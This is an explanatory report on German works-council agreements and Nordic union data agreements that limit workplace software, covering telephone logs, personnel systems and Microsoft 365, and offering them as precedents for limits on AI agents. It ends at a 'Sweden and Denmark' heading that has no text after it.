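# German and Nordic workplace agreements on software as precedents for limits on AI agents

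## How German and Nordic employees bargain over software

In Germany and the Nordic countries, employers negotiate with their employees' representatives over workplace software. These negotiations began in the 1970s with equipment such as telephone systems that log calls. They later covered SAP's business software and Microsoft 365, and since 2023 they have also covered generative AI. The two sides usually reach a written agreement on what data a system may record, what the employer may do with the data and when the employer must delete it.

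German and Nordic employees bargain over software under different legal rules. In Germany, the employer may not switch the software on until a body elected by the workplace's employees consents or a panel rules on the dispute. In the Nordic countries, unions bargain under national agreements. Employers there must inform the unions and negotiate with them, but in most cases employers can make the final decision.

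### The works council and its agreements

In Germany, the elected body is the works council (Betriebsrat). Every establishment with five or more employees has the right to elect one (Brenscheidt, 2026, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*). Many works council members belong to a union, but the council is a separate body. Unions bargain over pay and general conditions, often for a whole industry, while the works council deals with almost everything that happens inside the company.

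A works council's powers come from the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz), which is available in English from the Federal Ministry of Justice. The employer pays the council's expenses. They must meet at least once a month and discuss their differences "with an earnest desire to reach agreement". Neither may take industrial action against the other, so a works council cannot call a strike over software it opposes. Where a company has several works councils, they form a central works council to handle matters that the individual councils cannot settle within their own workplaces, often including company-wide software.

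A works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung) is a written agreement between an employer and its works council. Under section 77 of the Act, its terms apply "directly and mandatorily". They bind the employer and cover each employee, union member or not, without being copied into individual employment contracts. An employee can waive a right under the agreement only with the works council's consent. For limits on software, this is much stronger protection than individual consent, because an employer could otherwise ask each new recruit to accept more monitoring than the last.

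Either side may end a works agreement with three months' notice, unless the agreement provides otherwise. But on subjects where the Act allows a panel to impose a settlement, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Monitoring software is one of these subjects, so an employer who cancels a software agreement must keep observing its limits while the two sides negotiate the next one. Middel, a Berlin labour lawyer, notes in the legal opinion *Workplace surveillance in the light of employee data protection* that staff councils in public offices make equivalent agreements under federal and regional laws.

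### The veto over monitoring devices

Section 87 of the Act lists fourteen matters on which the works council has co-determination, meaning a legal right to withhold consent. Number 6 covers introducing and using "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Under section 90, which covers planned technical plant and working procedures, the employer need only inform the works council and consult it in good time. A works council that worries about workload or job content when new software arrives may have only this weaker right. But it has a veto if the software can also monitor people, so a good deal of German bargaining over software is based on the council's right over monitoring.

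The veto applies only to systems the employer wants to introduce. *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), by lawyers at the firm Noerr, describes it as a right of defence, which gives the works council a say in the form of electronic time recording once the employer has decided to introduce it. Middel also notes that the council has no right under number 6 to propose a system of its own.

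On 9 September 1975, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled that a device is "designed" to monitor under number 6 if it is suitable for monitoring. German lawyers call this the Produktograph case, after the recording device in dispute. The employer need not intend to monitor anyone or ever look at the data. The court reasoned that it makes no difference to the employee whether monitoring is the employer's aim or a side effect. Read literally, number 6 would cover time clocks and surveillance cameras but very little office software.

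Employers' lawyers have attacked this ruling ever since. *Perennial issue* (2021), a commentary from the large German law firm Luther, argues that "designed" does not mean "suitable", and that the legislature's explanatory memorandum referred to equipment whose purpose is to monitor. It adds that companies buy products like Microsoft Teams to make everyday work easier, and that the broad reading lets some works councils obstruct for the sake of obstructing.

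Luther has the stronger argument on the wording, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht bases its reading on the purpose of the veto, which it explained again in *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), a ruling on headsets in a clothing shop. Employees often cannot tell that a technical system is collecting data about them, and they usually cannot avoid it, whatever the employer intends. A test of intent would also be easy to get around, because an employer could install a system for one reason and find another use for its records a year later.

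Because software only has to be capable of monitoring employees to fall under the veto, almost all business software does, since it stores who did what and when. A document carries its author's name, for example, and a customer database records who last changed an entry. Lower courts have applied the veto even to simple office tools. Luther cites a 2018 decision of the higher labour court in Hamm on an attendance list in Microsoft Excel, where the program's sum function allowed the employer to process performance data, and a 2017 decision in Nuremberg on a shared Outlook calendar, which let the employer see how an employee spaced appointments. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, adds a company's Facebook page and Twitter account. The lawyer Rolf-Alexander Markgraf (2024) points out that the veto also covers systems that gather such data unintentionally or only store what another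 system collected.

The veto applies only if the data point to identifiable employees, a limit that gives an employer little help with any program that has personal log-ins. In the headset case, staff took any headset from a common pool and nobody recorded who had which, so the device data alone did not trigger the veto. It was triggered because managers could listen in on everyone's conversations. Figures for a whole group count only if the pressure on the group passes through to its members, as the court had earlier found for six to eight people on shared piecework. According to Luther, software updates need fresh consent only if they make closer or new kinds of monitoring possible.

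The Act has since gained three provisions on artificial intelligence. If a works council has to assess an AI system, the Act treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council does not have to prove that it needs one. Employers must inform the council about planned uses of AI in working procedures. The council's right to approve guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals still applies when AI helps to draft them. None of these provisions gives the council a veto over AI as such. Like the Excel list, an AI tool comes under number 6 because it can record what a particular employee did.

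### What happens when the two sides cannot agree

A deadlock goes to the conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle). Sections 76 and 87 lay down the procedure:

1. Either side may call for the committee. On a matter under section 87 the other side cannot block it.
2. Employer and works council each appoint the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they cannot agree on the chair or on the number of members, the labour court decides.
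3. If one side appoints nobody, or its members stay away, the chair and those present go ahead without them.
4. After an oral hearing the members vote, at first without the chair. If the vote is a tie, they resume the discussion and vote again, and this time the chair votes too.
5. The committee puts its decision, the award, in writing. It must give fair weight to the interests of both the business and the employees concerned.
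6. The award takes the place of an agreement. A side that thinks the committee exceeded its powers has two weeks to go to the labour court.

The employer pays for all of this, including the fees of the chair and any outside members. It also has to delay the software, so it has reasons to settle early. The prospect of a committee influences many negotiations that never reach one.

An early telephone case shows the whole procedure. The legal publisher Haufe reproduces the Federal Labour Court's 1986 decision under the title *Mitbestimmung bei Telefondatenerfassung* (co-determination in telephone logging). A steel trading company had installed a Siemens telephone system that recorded calls, and could not agree with its works council on how to use it. The two sides went to a conciliation committee, where they signed a works agreement on most points on 7 May 1983 and left the committee to decide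 which data the system would record about outgoing calls. The committee's award allowed the system to log the date, time, cost and full number of every long-distance business call.

The works council thought this went too far, arguing among other things that the employer could check calls just as well if the system dropped the last two digits of each number. It challenged the award thirteen days later and lost in three courts. The federal judges held that an award has the same legal character as a works agreement and that this one broke no law.

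A works council's "veto" can keep a system switched off while a dispute lasts, but the council may not be able to keep it off for good, since the employer can take the matter to a committee whose chair may side with management. The council does get a share in writing the rules. The 1986 decision explicitly extends co-determination to which data on behaviour and performance a system records, and what the employer may use the system to derive from them.

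### The Nordic route

Nordic employees bargain mainly through unions, under rules that start at national level. In Norway, the union confederation LO and the employers' confederation NHO conclude a basic agreement (Hovedavtalen), which forms the first part of the collective agreements that their member organisations sign. The *Basic Agreement of 1994* contains a chapter on information, cooperation and codetermination, and its supplements include one general agreement on technological development and computer-based systems and another on control measures in enterprises. Local shop stewards negotiate within this framework, and a company can conclude its own agreement on a particular system.

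In Norway, management and shop stewards first negotiate a dispute themselves and sign minutes that record both positions. If they fail to agree, each side must pass the dispute to its union or employers' association, or to LO and NHO, and talks must begin within eight days of a written request. Disputes over what the agreement means can go to the Labour Court, but only LO and NHO may bring a case under the Basic Agreement. A German works council can go to the local labour court itself. Norwegian employees may not strike while a collective agreement is in force.

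These arrangements include no panel that either side can call in to write the rules for a new system. If talks over new software end without agreement, management can generally go ahead under its right to direct the work, and the union's complaint will then be that the employer informed it too late or did not negotiate properly. Sweden's Co-Determination in the Workplace Act of 1976 is similar. The employer must negotiate with the union before any major change, including at national level if necessary, but may then decide alone. "Codetermination" in the English names of Nordic laws and agreements therefore usually means something weaker than the German right.

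A Nordic national agreement can bind many companies without a new fight in each workplace, and the unions behind it can strike when agreements come up for renewal, which works councils cannot do. But under the 1994 text, LO could demand a collective agreement only where the company belonged to NHO and had organised employees. In Germany, employees have the right to elect a works council but no duty to do so, and a workplace that never elected one has no council to exercise the veto.

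### Three clauses, and three meanings of "enforceable"

Three kinds of clause recur in the agreements. Purpose binding allows the employer to use data, or a whole system, only for purposes the agreement lists. A deletion period sets when the employer must erase recorded data. An evaluation ban forbids the employer from using system data to judge an individual's performance or behaviour. The steel trader's 1983 telephone agreement already had a version of each, but its evaluation ban was narrow because the employer could still use the logs to catch private calls disguised as business calls.

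People who call such clauses enforceable can mean quite different things:

- **Enforceable by veto:** the employees' side can stop the software before the employer switches it on. In the headset case the works council asked for exactly this, an order against using the system until it consented or an award replaced its consent. It failed only because the right belonged to the company's central works council, which had already signed an agreement.
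- **Enforceable by settings:** the limit is part of how the system runs. The 1983 agreement ruled out any recording of incoming calls, and if the telephone system never records them, nobody can misuse the record.
- **Enforceable in court:** after a breach, a judge gives the works council or the employee a remedy.

A clause can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. Suppose a works council withholds its consent to a cloud program until the employer signs a ban on using it to evaluate employees. The council can enforce that ban by veto, but the program may still show every manager a usage report on each member of the team. The veto also doesn't determine what a court will do for an employee whose manager has read that report.

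Vendors maintain and update cloud software, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. Luther warns that this can lead to an unnoticed breach of co-determination. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, called the deployer to distinguish it from the company that built the system, is in much the same position. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using other software, with limited human direction.

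A deployer usually cannot change the model inside an agent, but it can decide which data and programs the agent may access, what the agent's records contain, who reads them and how long they are kept. German and Nordic workplace agreements are a precedent for AI because employers have used them for about fifty years to accept binding limits on the same kinds of decisions about telephone systems and office software, which they did not build either.

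## What German agreements say, from telephone logging to Microsoft 365

German employers must make works agreements available to their own staff but need not publish them, so outsiders depend on collections such as the archive of the Hans Böckler Foundation, the research foundation of Germany's trade union confederation. Works councils and staff councils send in their agreements, and the foundation publishes extracts with the industry and year but no company name. *Veröffentlichungen ab 2019*, the foundation's guide to this material, presents it as a way for councils to learn from each other when they draft their own agreements.

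*Machine Learning Anwendungen in der betrieblichen Praxis* (Thieltges, 2020) examines 29 of these agreements, all on information technology and chosen for their rules on how the employer may evaluate data. The archive held no suitable agreement on AI at the time, so Thieltges, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, checked which older clauses would still work if an employer ran machine learning on the same data. This makes the analysis a good guide to loopholes.

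Thieltges warns that the collection is not representative. It probably leans towards the stronger texts, since the foundation's appeal for contributions asks councils whether they have concluded a good agreement. The archive also holds only what the two sides signed. *Telekommunikation* (Thannheiser and Mischewski, 2014) analyses 107 telephone agreements from the same archive, and its foreword acknowledges that the foundation does not know the background in the workplaces concerned. The texts therefore show that at least one employer agreed to a given limit, and what that employer could still do without breaking it, but not how many employers accept such a limit or whether managers obey it.

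### Telephone logs

The steel trading company's 1983 agreement, which Haufe reproduces at length, begins by stating that the company is introducing call logging to record and control the cost of outside calls, and will use the system only within the limits of the agreement. Employees dialled 0 for an outside line if the call was business and 9 if it was private. For private long-distance calls, the system kept the date, time and charges but not the number dialled. For local calls, whether business or private, it kept only the monthly units and cost for each extension. Employees received the printout of their private calls in a sealed envelope. The list ended with a ban on recording or storing any other data.

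The company also had to physically erase the stored data as soon as it had printed them. A separate clause covered the printouts. Paper gave some protection in 1983, because anyone who wanted to compare hundreds of calls had to read through them. The company promised not to link the data by machine with other data or feed them into other programs. It also could not make "reverse" telephone books, which list names by number.

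The evaluation ban covered only "other forms" of monitoring behaviour and performance by machine, so management could still use the logs to catch disguised private calls and to give employees instructions. An employee who repeatedly ignored these instructions risked a warning, a transfer or dismissal. In return, the company needed the works council's consent, or a court order replacing it, before transferring an employee for ignoring instructions or dismissing one with notice.

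That works council failed to get even two digits of each number removed, but other employers later agreed to cut more. A glass and ceramics company in Thannheiser and Mischewski's collection cut three digits from incoming and outgoing numbers in 2007, and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin cuts four from the numbers its staff dial on business calls. Cutting three digits leaves up to 1,000 lines, and cutting four leaves up to 10,000. The employer can still see the area code, which explains the charge, but not whom the employee rang. The number can be the most sensitive item in the log, and Haufe's *Telefondatenerfassung bei einem angestellten Psychologen* records that an employer may not log the numbers a staff psychologist dials to reach clients.

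However, large organisations usually have one main number followed by an extension, so cutting the last digits hides the person but still shows the company. The date and time also remain, so an employer with a second record of the same call, such as an entry in a customer database, can match the two. Agreements that shorten numbers therefore also need to ban linking the data with other records.

Agreements that give the employer only totals go further, because the employer never receives a record of single calls. Under one agreement from 2000, the system discards the number when the call ends and stores only the summed charge units for accounting by cost centre, the unit that bears an expense, often a department. A research organisation's 2006 agreement gives the managers responsible for each cost centre a monthly overview of costs by extension, with no details of calls. Under this second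 rule, a manager could still rank staff by telephone cost every month where employees have their own phones, because a total per extension is then a total per person.

Billing sets a lower limit on how long employers keep call records, because employees need them to dispute a charge. One research organisation gave employees 60 days to object. Under a public authority's 2006 agreement, the employer erases data on private calls four weeks after billing, or after the final settlement of any dispute. Other agreements set a fixed limit. A bank overwrites its records after five days, a chemical company erases them after a month, and another public authority erases them after six months. The Freie Universität Berlin can keep them for up to 24 months, and two years of call times can reveal a lot about someone's working habits.

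Flat-rate tariffs have since removed the original reason for much of this logging. Thannheiser and Mischewski point out that an employer that pays nothing for individual calls has no charges to pass on and no need to record the data. Under a strict purpose clause, the logging would then have to stop.

The biggest loophole in the telephone agreements is that nearly all 107 allow the employer to look more closely if it suspects misuse. Only one defines misuse, giving the example of private calls made without the private code, and none explains what makes a suspicion "well-founded". One public authority checks a random sample of at least two per cent of records or employees every year, without needing any suspicion. The better agreements control who opens the records. At one chemical company, both the data protection officer and the works council must consent before anyone runs the analysis.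 Requiring consent is probably more useful than defining misuse, because the employer has to explain its suspicion to someone who can refuse.

### Personnel systems and the closed list

A telephone agreement can limit what the system records. A personnel system needs salaries, absences and job histories to work, so negotiators also limit the reports managers may draw from it. Thieltges quotes agreements on SuccessFactors, SAP's cloud personnel software, and on comparable products.

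A chemical company's 2016 agreement on MyHR, a SuccessFactors module, defines a report as a summary of data fields that goes beyond viewing, editing or printing them. The employer may always produce reports to meet legal or official requirements, to check payroll, or to keep the system secure and working. It may also produce anonymous reports covering at least seven employees. It may produce other reports only if the agreement regulates them.

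The definition has a gap, because a manager who opens ten personnel records one after another and copies the figures onto a notepad has viewed data but not produced a report. The agreement handles exports better. The employer may not build other databases from MyHR data unless both sides expressly agree, and it may use office software to present results but not to store the data permanently.

The strictest closed list comes from a business services company's 2013 agreement on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and running projects. An annex lists all reports on identifiable people "completely and finally" ("vollständig und abschließend"), with the purpose, data fields, filters and recipients of each. The company must also prevent anyone from producing reports with programs outside SharePoint. A works council can check compliance by comparing the reports in the system with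 the annex, without knowing what any manager intends.

But the annex is complete only for reports that refer to people, so a report on machines, customers or whole teams can be left out, even if someone who knows the workplace can tell whose work it shows. The limits may also apply to only one program. A software company's 2016 agreement on Workforce Analytics, the SuccessFactors reporting tool, documents in detail which source figures go into which metrics and who may see them, but it expressly does not regulate the system that supplies the data.

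A land transport company's 2014 agreement on PeopleSoft, a competing personnel system, limits the content and recipients of each report to what a specific personnel task objectively requires. Its annexes set out the purposes, the data and the access rights of each level of management. The company must also control connections to other software. It may pass personal data to another program only if that program has its own works agreement, if it keeps to the same purposes and reports, or if the works council for the whole corporate group has approved the connection. Without a rule like this, an employer can copy data from a strictly regulated system into one with no limits.

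Some employers accept that new reports need the works council's consent. A 2014 agreement allows a bank to evaluate employee data only to meet legal or supervisory requirements. If a query would allow conclusions about employees, the works council must approve it first. The bank may not collect data "in reserve" ("aus Vorratsgründen"), that is, without a present need. Thieltges thinks this practically rules out data mining, the search for patterns in large stores of data, because such software usually needs continuous access to the sources.

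How much the ban on collecting data in reserve limits an employer depends on the purposes listed beside it, because an employer that can name a purpose, however broad, can say it is not collecting in reserve. The bank's list is short, so the ban does limit collection, although a regulated bank can probably justify a good deal as a supervisory requirement. The bank must also stop collecting when the original purpose lapses, and it needs the council's consent to change a purpose if the change could affect employee data. Thieltges sees a difficulty with systems that keep learning from new data. Their purpose never ends, so the duty to stop may never apply. For these systems, requiring the council's consent to changes is the more useful protection.

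A publishing company's 2017 agreement in principle bars reports that refer to individuals, but one exception can undo this rule. The employer may report on single employees and on groups of fewer than five for "business analysis" ("betriebswirtschaftliche Analyse"), though not to monitor performance or behaviour. For example, calculating the cost of each case by clerk is ordinary business analysis, but the resulting table also ranks the clerks. Thieltges concludes that the employer could track people and even feed the data into scoring models, as long as the work passes as business analysis. A narrower purpose, such as dividing the month's costs between departments, would not justify a table with a row for each clerk.

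### Why a minimum of seven can still expose one person

A minimum group size is supposed to let managers see how a team is doing without seeing data on individuals. The chemical company's agreement sets the minimum at seven employees. Someone may still be able to work out one person's figure by comparing reports on two groups that differ only by that person.

Suppose a report covers eight clerks who handled an average of 50 cases. A second report leaves out one clerk and covers the other seven, who averaged 48. Both reports meet the minimum.

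- Eight clerks at 50 cases make 8 × 50 = 400.
- Seven clerks at 48 cases make 7 × 48 = 336.
- The missing clerk handled 400 − 336 = 64.

The manager now knows exactly how many cases one person handled. If the software rounded both averages to whole numbers, the manager could still work out that the missing clerk handled between 57 and 70 cases, clearly more than the rest of the team.

A works council could argue that the second report is not "anonymous", since the first one reveals who is missing. But software that checks only how many people each report covers will release both.

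Applying the minimum to differences as well, so that no one can draw two reports whose groups differ by fewer than seven people, would block the example above, where the groups differ by one. It would not stop someone from combining three reports. Suppose a department of 22 people has one report on the whole department, one on a team of seven and one on a separate team of 14. The department differs from the small team by 15 people and from the large team by eight, so every pair of reports is allowed. Subtracting both teams from the department still leaves one person's data.

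A safer rule is to divide the staff into fixed groups of at least seven and let every report cover one or more whole groups. A manager who adds and subtracts these reports then cannot isolate anything smaller than a whole group. Eight clerks would form one group, so no report could cover only seven of them. The rule also excludes free filtering, because a filter for age, sex or working hours would split a group. When someone leaves, the employer should keep that person's work in past totals. Otherwise a manager can compare a year's total before and after the recalculation to work out that person's share.

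Fixed groups belong in the closed list, next to the filters and recipients, where the works council can check them. They prevent the arithmetic but leave two other problems. If a whole group made no errors, the total reveals every member's record. A shared figure can also put pressure on a small team, as in the piecework case, where the groups were about as small as a minimum of seven would allow.

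### Office 365 and Microsoft 365

Office 365, which Microsoft now mostly sells as Microsoft 365, stores employees' mail, calendars and documents on Microsoft's servers. Thieltges, in *Einführung und Anwendung von Office 365*, describes two analysis tools that the package included at the time. MyAnalytics showed employees their own activity, including "focus hours" calculated partly from keystrokes and time spent in a program. Workplace Analytics compared individuals, teams and divisions, and could predict how likely people were to leave.

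A land transport company's 2018 agreement covers another function, which suggests files and contacts to each employee based on what the employee reads, rates, quotes and downloads, and on recent contacts. Only the employee sees the suggestions, and the employer and third parties have no right to view the "individual suggestion and display function". Thieltges points out that this clause covers the display but not the data used to produce the suggestions. The software must analyse who opened what and who deals with whom, and an employer with access to the same records could build a profile of the employee without opening the display. Thieltges suggests a general ban on accessing or processing the data for tracking and profiling.

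Switching a function off is more reliable than forbidding people to look at its results. The older telephone agreements contain good models. One public authority left features for secretly listening to calls switched off, and an insurer agreed that technical locks take priority over rules of conduct wherever they are practical. A publishing company's 2018 agreement on the rollout of Office 365 bans the use of the package for monitoring, but its published text has no clause that turns off MyAnalytics or Workplace Analytics. An annex lists the modules on trial and the people testing them, and the company must extend the annex before it adds a module, so an analysis tool not listed there should stay off. The works council may log on at short notice, in the presence of a named administrator, to check the settings.

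Two further annexes list what data is stored and why, and who has access to it. If any of the three annexes has to change, the company must inform the works council immediately and respect any applicable co-determination rights. The agreement itself gives the council no veto over the annexes, so the council's power to stop a change comes from the Works Constitution Act. The two sides meant this agreement to cover only the rollout and planned to follow it with a final one once they knew the configuration.

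Cloud updates make such annexes hard to keep accurate, because the vendor is not a party to the works agreement. At the software company with Workforce Analytics, SuccessFactors received an update every quarter. Some changes were compulsory for every customer, and the agreement describes these as only improving performance, security, usability and accessibility. The employer had to pass the vendor's release notes to the works council without delay, and the council kept its co-determination rights over other extensions. This avoids a negotiation over every small repair, but it relies on how the vendor classifies its changes.

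The chemical company's MyHR agreement has a better test. The employer may accept updates for purposes such as security or usability only if they leave the functions unchanged and process no additional personal data. If the vendor makes other changes, the company may keep using MyHR until the works council has exercised its rights, but it may not use anything it learns from the change in the meantime to justify measures such as a warning or dismissal. A dispute procedure applies if the company and the council cannot agree. The employer's own changes need the central works council's consent in advance. This is a workable compromise for software whose updates the customer cannot stop, but the council can no longer block a new function from the first day, and managers may see the new data while the talks continue.

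Some employers combine data from many systems in one store, known as a data lake. A software company's 2018 agreement forbids anyone to identify people by combining non-personal data in the lake, or to merge the lake's data with data from elsewhere. It also declares that the lake contains no personal data and that data therefore need no anonymisation on entry. Thieltges doubts this, because enough records without names can together identify one person. For example, a log may show that a machine started at 6.02, and a shift plan may show that only one person was there. The company can find a forbidden link between two databases, but nobody can detect a supervisor making the same link from memory.

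Deletion rules for software vary even more than those for telephones. Four agreements in Thieltges's analysis show the range:

| Agreement | Deletion rule | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Postal company, 2016 | Automatic deletion of activity logs after one month at most, unless the law or another agreement requires otherwise | User IDs in transaction records, for finding the person responsible in a single case |
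| Publishing company, 2018, Office 365 | Deletion of personal data "when they are no longer needed", with details to follow in the final agreement | All the data, until someone decides that the need has ended |
| Car maker, 2016, personnel reporting | Deletion of individual records under a deletion plan | Combined data and finished reports |
| Chemical company, 2016, Office 365 | No duty to delete log data inside emails and documents | Log data for as long as the file exists |

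The postal company's text is the most complete. The company may use logs only for fixing errors, data protection, security, optimising the system and, where necessary, dividing costs. Only administrators have access, and backups may be used only to restore lost data. The car maker deletes the individual records but may keep the reports it made from them, even though a manager is more likely to read a report than a raw record. Thieltges recommends applying the deletion period to combined data and reports as well, or giving them a specific purpose of their own.

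After an employer deletes its own copy of the data, the cloud provider may still hold a backup or have a contractual right to use the data. In the commentary on the Office 365 agreement, Thieltges advises employers to agree with the provider on a binding deletion plan with specific deadlines.

### What an evaluation ban can prove

Evaluation bans range from precise to almost empty. A 2014 agreement on OneClaim, a program for handling insurance claims, forbids checking employees' performance or behaviour or comparing employees with one another. The publishing company's Office 365 agreement forbids using the data to check working hours or the amount of work. An engineering company's 2017 agreement bans using personal reports for "impermissible" monitoring of performance or behaviour, but it does not explain which monitoring is permissible, so the ban adds little to what other rules already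 forbid.

Even a precise ban is hard to enforce when the manager may lawfully see the data. For example, a team leader may be allowed to open a report on unfinished cases to share out the work, but the same report shows who finishes the fewest. If that person later receives a poor appraisal, the works council has to show that the report influenced it, which Thieltges notes is difficult because the agreement allows the report. Access roles and closed lists prevent more of this misuse than the ban does, because they limit who can open reports and which reports exist.

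Some employers have therefore accepted consequences for using data in breach of an agreement. At the publishing company, such data may not serve as evidence in court. A wholesale company must reverse any disciplinary measure based on such data if the employee or the works council asks. Thieltges notes that the wholesale clause covers only data that the employer collected, processed or used in breach of the agreement. Data from a permitted use can still support a dismissal.

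The SharePoint agreement of 2013 goes furthest. Measures based on data obtained in breach of the agreement have no effect, and the company must make good any disadvantage to the employee. In case of doubt, the company, which controls the system and its logs, must prove that it obtained the data in line with the agreement. This rule helps once the employer takes a visible step, such as a warning, but does little against a team leader who reads a permitted report and quietly gives the better assignments to someone else.

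## Nordic data agreements since the 1970s

German works councils usually negotiate about one product at a time and learn how it works as they go. Around 1970, the Norwegian metalworkers' union decided to study computers before bargaining over them. The national agreements that grew out of this decision look less balanced than the German ones. They cover in detail who must understand a new system and help to design it, but contain little on what the employer may later do with the data.

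### A union commissions its own research

In the late 1960s, local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking head office about numerically controlled machines, which cut metal by following coded instructions. Head office was just as unsure about them. Kristen Nygaard, research director at the Norwegian Computing Center, a public research institute, had been lecturing at the trade unions' school since 1967. He had designed the programming language Simula with Ole-Johan Dahl, and did not want such tools to benefit only owners and employers. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) recounts these events, and Elgsaas sat on the steering committee of the project that followed.

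The union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treat people as a "mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. The union then applied for public research money, the first such application from a trade union, to gain knowledge "at least equal to that which is available to the employers". The committee handling the application met in the offices of the engineering employers' association, which tried to move the project to the technical university in Trondheim, away from the Computing Center's "radical researchers". The union's leaders refused, and work began at the Computing Center in January 1971 with Nygaard in charge. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without the employers taking part.

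The researchers first planned to take the conventional approach of examining the planning and control systems then entering the engineering industry and writing reports about them. Nygaard soon saw that shop stewards might not use the reports or even read them, and in the autumn of 1971 the steering committee redefined a result as any action by the union, at head office or in a branch, that used the project's support to give members more influence over data processing at work. Under this definition, a report was useful only if it led to such an action.

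The project group finished a textbook for shop stewards on planning, control and data processing in May 1972. That summer, union branches at four companies began using it to investigate their own workplaces, with help from outside experts and company staff. At Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer, the branch evaluated a new control system. The branch at the electrical firm NEBB in Oslo examined control systems, organisation and working conditions together. At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, members drew up an action programme on company policy, and at the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes they assessed, among other things, the plans for a new production building. By the spring of 1973, about 120 people had helped produce eight reports.

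Elgsaas and Hegna do not record whether any of the four employers changed a system because of this work. By the project's own definition of a result, the unions' later actions are a better test of the work.

### From a tyre factory to the whole country

In 1974 Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control its production of car tyres. The union branch asked Nygaard for help in the talks, which led to what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using the company's data systems. In 1975 LO and the Norwegian Employers' Confederation (N.A.F., a forerunner of NHO) signed a national framework agreement on computer-based systems. The government and the public-sector unions concluded a similar one.

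Whereas a German works agreement applies only to the company that signed it, the Norwegian framework, later a supplement to the basic agreement, covered every company bound by collective agreements between the two confederations' members, even where the union branch had never dealt with a computer.

Norway's Parliament went further in the Working Environment Act of 1977. Section 12 required employers to keep employees and their representatives informed about systems for planning and carrying out work, train them to understand these systems and let them take part in designing them. These duties applied to every enterprise, with or without a collective agreement, and whether or not the system ran on a computer. Section 4-2 of the present Act contains much the same duties.

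Elgsaas and Hegna call both the 1975 agreement and the provision in the Act direct results of the metalworkers' project. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the links are easy to follow. The Labour Party was in government and had strong ties to LO, and the member of parliament who steered the bill through had led a union branch at a large shipyard. Elgsaas and Hegna concede that a few people drove much of Norway's policy on computers. That helps explain how an idea from one tyre factory became national law within three years, and why this might be hard to repeat in a larger country.

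### What the national text requires

LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978) recognises the shop stewards whom employees elect under the data agreement. It also requires each company to discuss with its shop stewards what personal information it may record and how to store and use it. The company's rules must conform to both the data agreement and the law. LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1982* (1982) includes the full text of a general agreement on technological development and computer-based systems, which covers production machinery, administration and control systems, and the storage of personal data. Personal data means any information traceable to a particular employee by name or identification code, so the agreement also covers systems that use staff numbers instead of names.

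The company must tell the shop stewards about its plans as early as possible, in language that non-specialists can understand. It must consider social effects along with technical and financial ones, for example by analysing in advance how a system will affect jobs, routines and contact between colleagues. But the deadline for consultation is weak, because the company only has to let shop stewards give their views before it implements its decisions, which could be after it has signed the contract with the supplier.

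The closest Norwegian equivalent to purpose binding is a clause under which a company should clearly define what a computer system is for when planning and introducing it, and may use the system for other purposes only after discussions with the shop stewards. Suppose a factory introduces a planning system to schedule its machines, and a year later a manager wants to use the same data to compare the machine operators. A German employer would need the works council's consent, while a Norwegian employer would only have to discuss the change with the shop stewards. The Norwegian employer can't change the purpose in secret, and the shop stewards can object before the change is made, but the employer can go ahead without their agreement.

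To give employees more help with understanding systems, the agreement lets them choose a special representative for technology, now known as the data shop steward (*datatillitsvalgt*). In larger companies they may choose several, who should form a working group. The steward has access to all documents about the equipment and programs that the agreement covers. The company must provide enough training for the steward to play an active part in systems design, and the agreement gives courses in systems work and project administration as examples. Stewards may also use the company's experts to a reasonable extent. If they want an outside expert, they need management's consent and must go through their confederation, but the company normally pays.

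The company may collect, store and use personal data only if it has good reason based on its operations. It must establish which types of data its computers will handle, and draw up instructions for storage and use together with the shop stewards. If they cannot agree, either side may take the matter to the confederations. The national text contains no deletion period and no ban on the employer judging individuals by the data. A branch could ask for both in the local instructions, or in the special agreement that the two sides must try to reach if either requests one.

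The confederations did require consent in the same basic agreement's supplement on work studies, which use stopwatches and standard times to set piece rates. In 1982 an employer could not apply piece rates built on standard-time systems without an agreement between the two sides. The 2022–2025 version, by LO and NHO, goes further and presupposes that the local parties agree before the company introduces such studies at all. It applies only where there is a mathematical link between the results and pay, so a manager who measures people for any other reason does not need the union's agreement under it. This is the closest the Norwegian text comes to the German veto over monitoring, and it exists because unions had been bargaining over piece rates, not because of computers.

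### Rules on control measures

By 1982 the confederations were dealing with monitoring separately. Under a new paragraph in the basic agreement, the parties in each company must discuss internal control measures, and employers should avoid continuous television monitoring of individual employees as far as possible. A separate supplement requires employers to have objective grounds for a control measure, go no further than necessary and treat employees or groups of employees equally.

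The shop stewards must hear of a planned control measure in time to give their views before the company decides. This is earlier than the data agreement requires for other systems, so it can matter a good deal whether the two sides treat a new program as a planning tool or as a control measure. Employees must learn the measure's purpose and practical consequences before it starts. The two sides must also discuss how long to keep the material and when to erase it, within the limits of data protection law. The company remains responsible if it hires an outside firm to carry out the measure. This rule fits cloud software fairly well, though it was probably written with security guards in mind.

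Parliament later wrote similar rules into chapter 9 of the Working Environment Act of 2005, which also covers companies without a collective agreement. A control measure must have an objective justification in the business and must not place a disproportionate burden on employees. The employer must discuss the need for the measure, its design and its introduction with the employees' representatives as early as possible, and inform employees of its purpose, practical effects and likely duration. The employer and the representatives must then regularly review whether the measure is still necessary. Many German works agreements have no such review requirement and can run unchanged for years.

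Chapter 9 does not give the representatives a veto either. Any firm limit on how Norwegian employers reuse data comes largely from data protection law. The Supreme Court applied that law in 2013 to an employer that had compared a refuse truck's GPS records with a driver's timesheets.

### Sweden and Denmark

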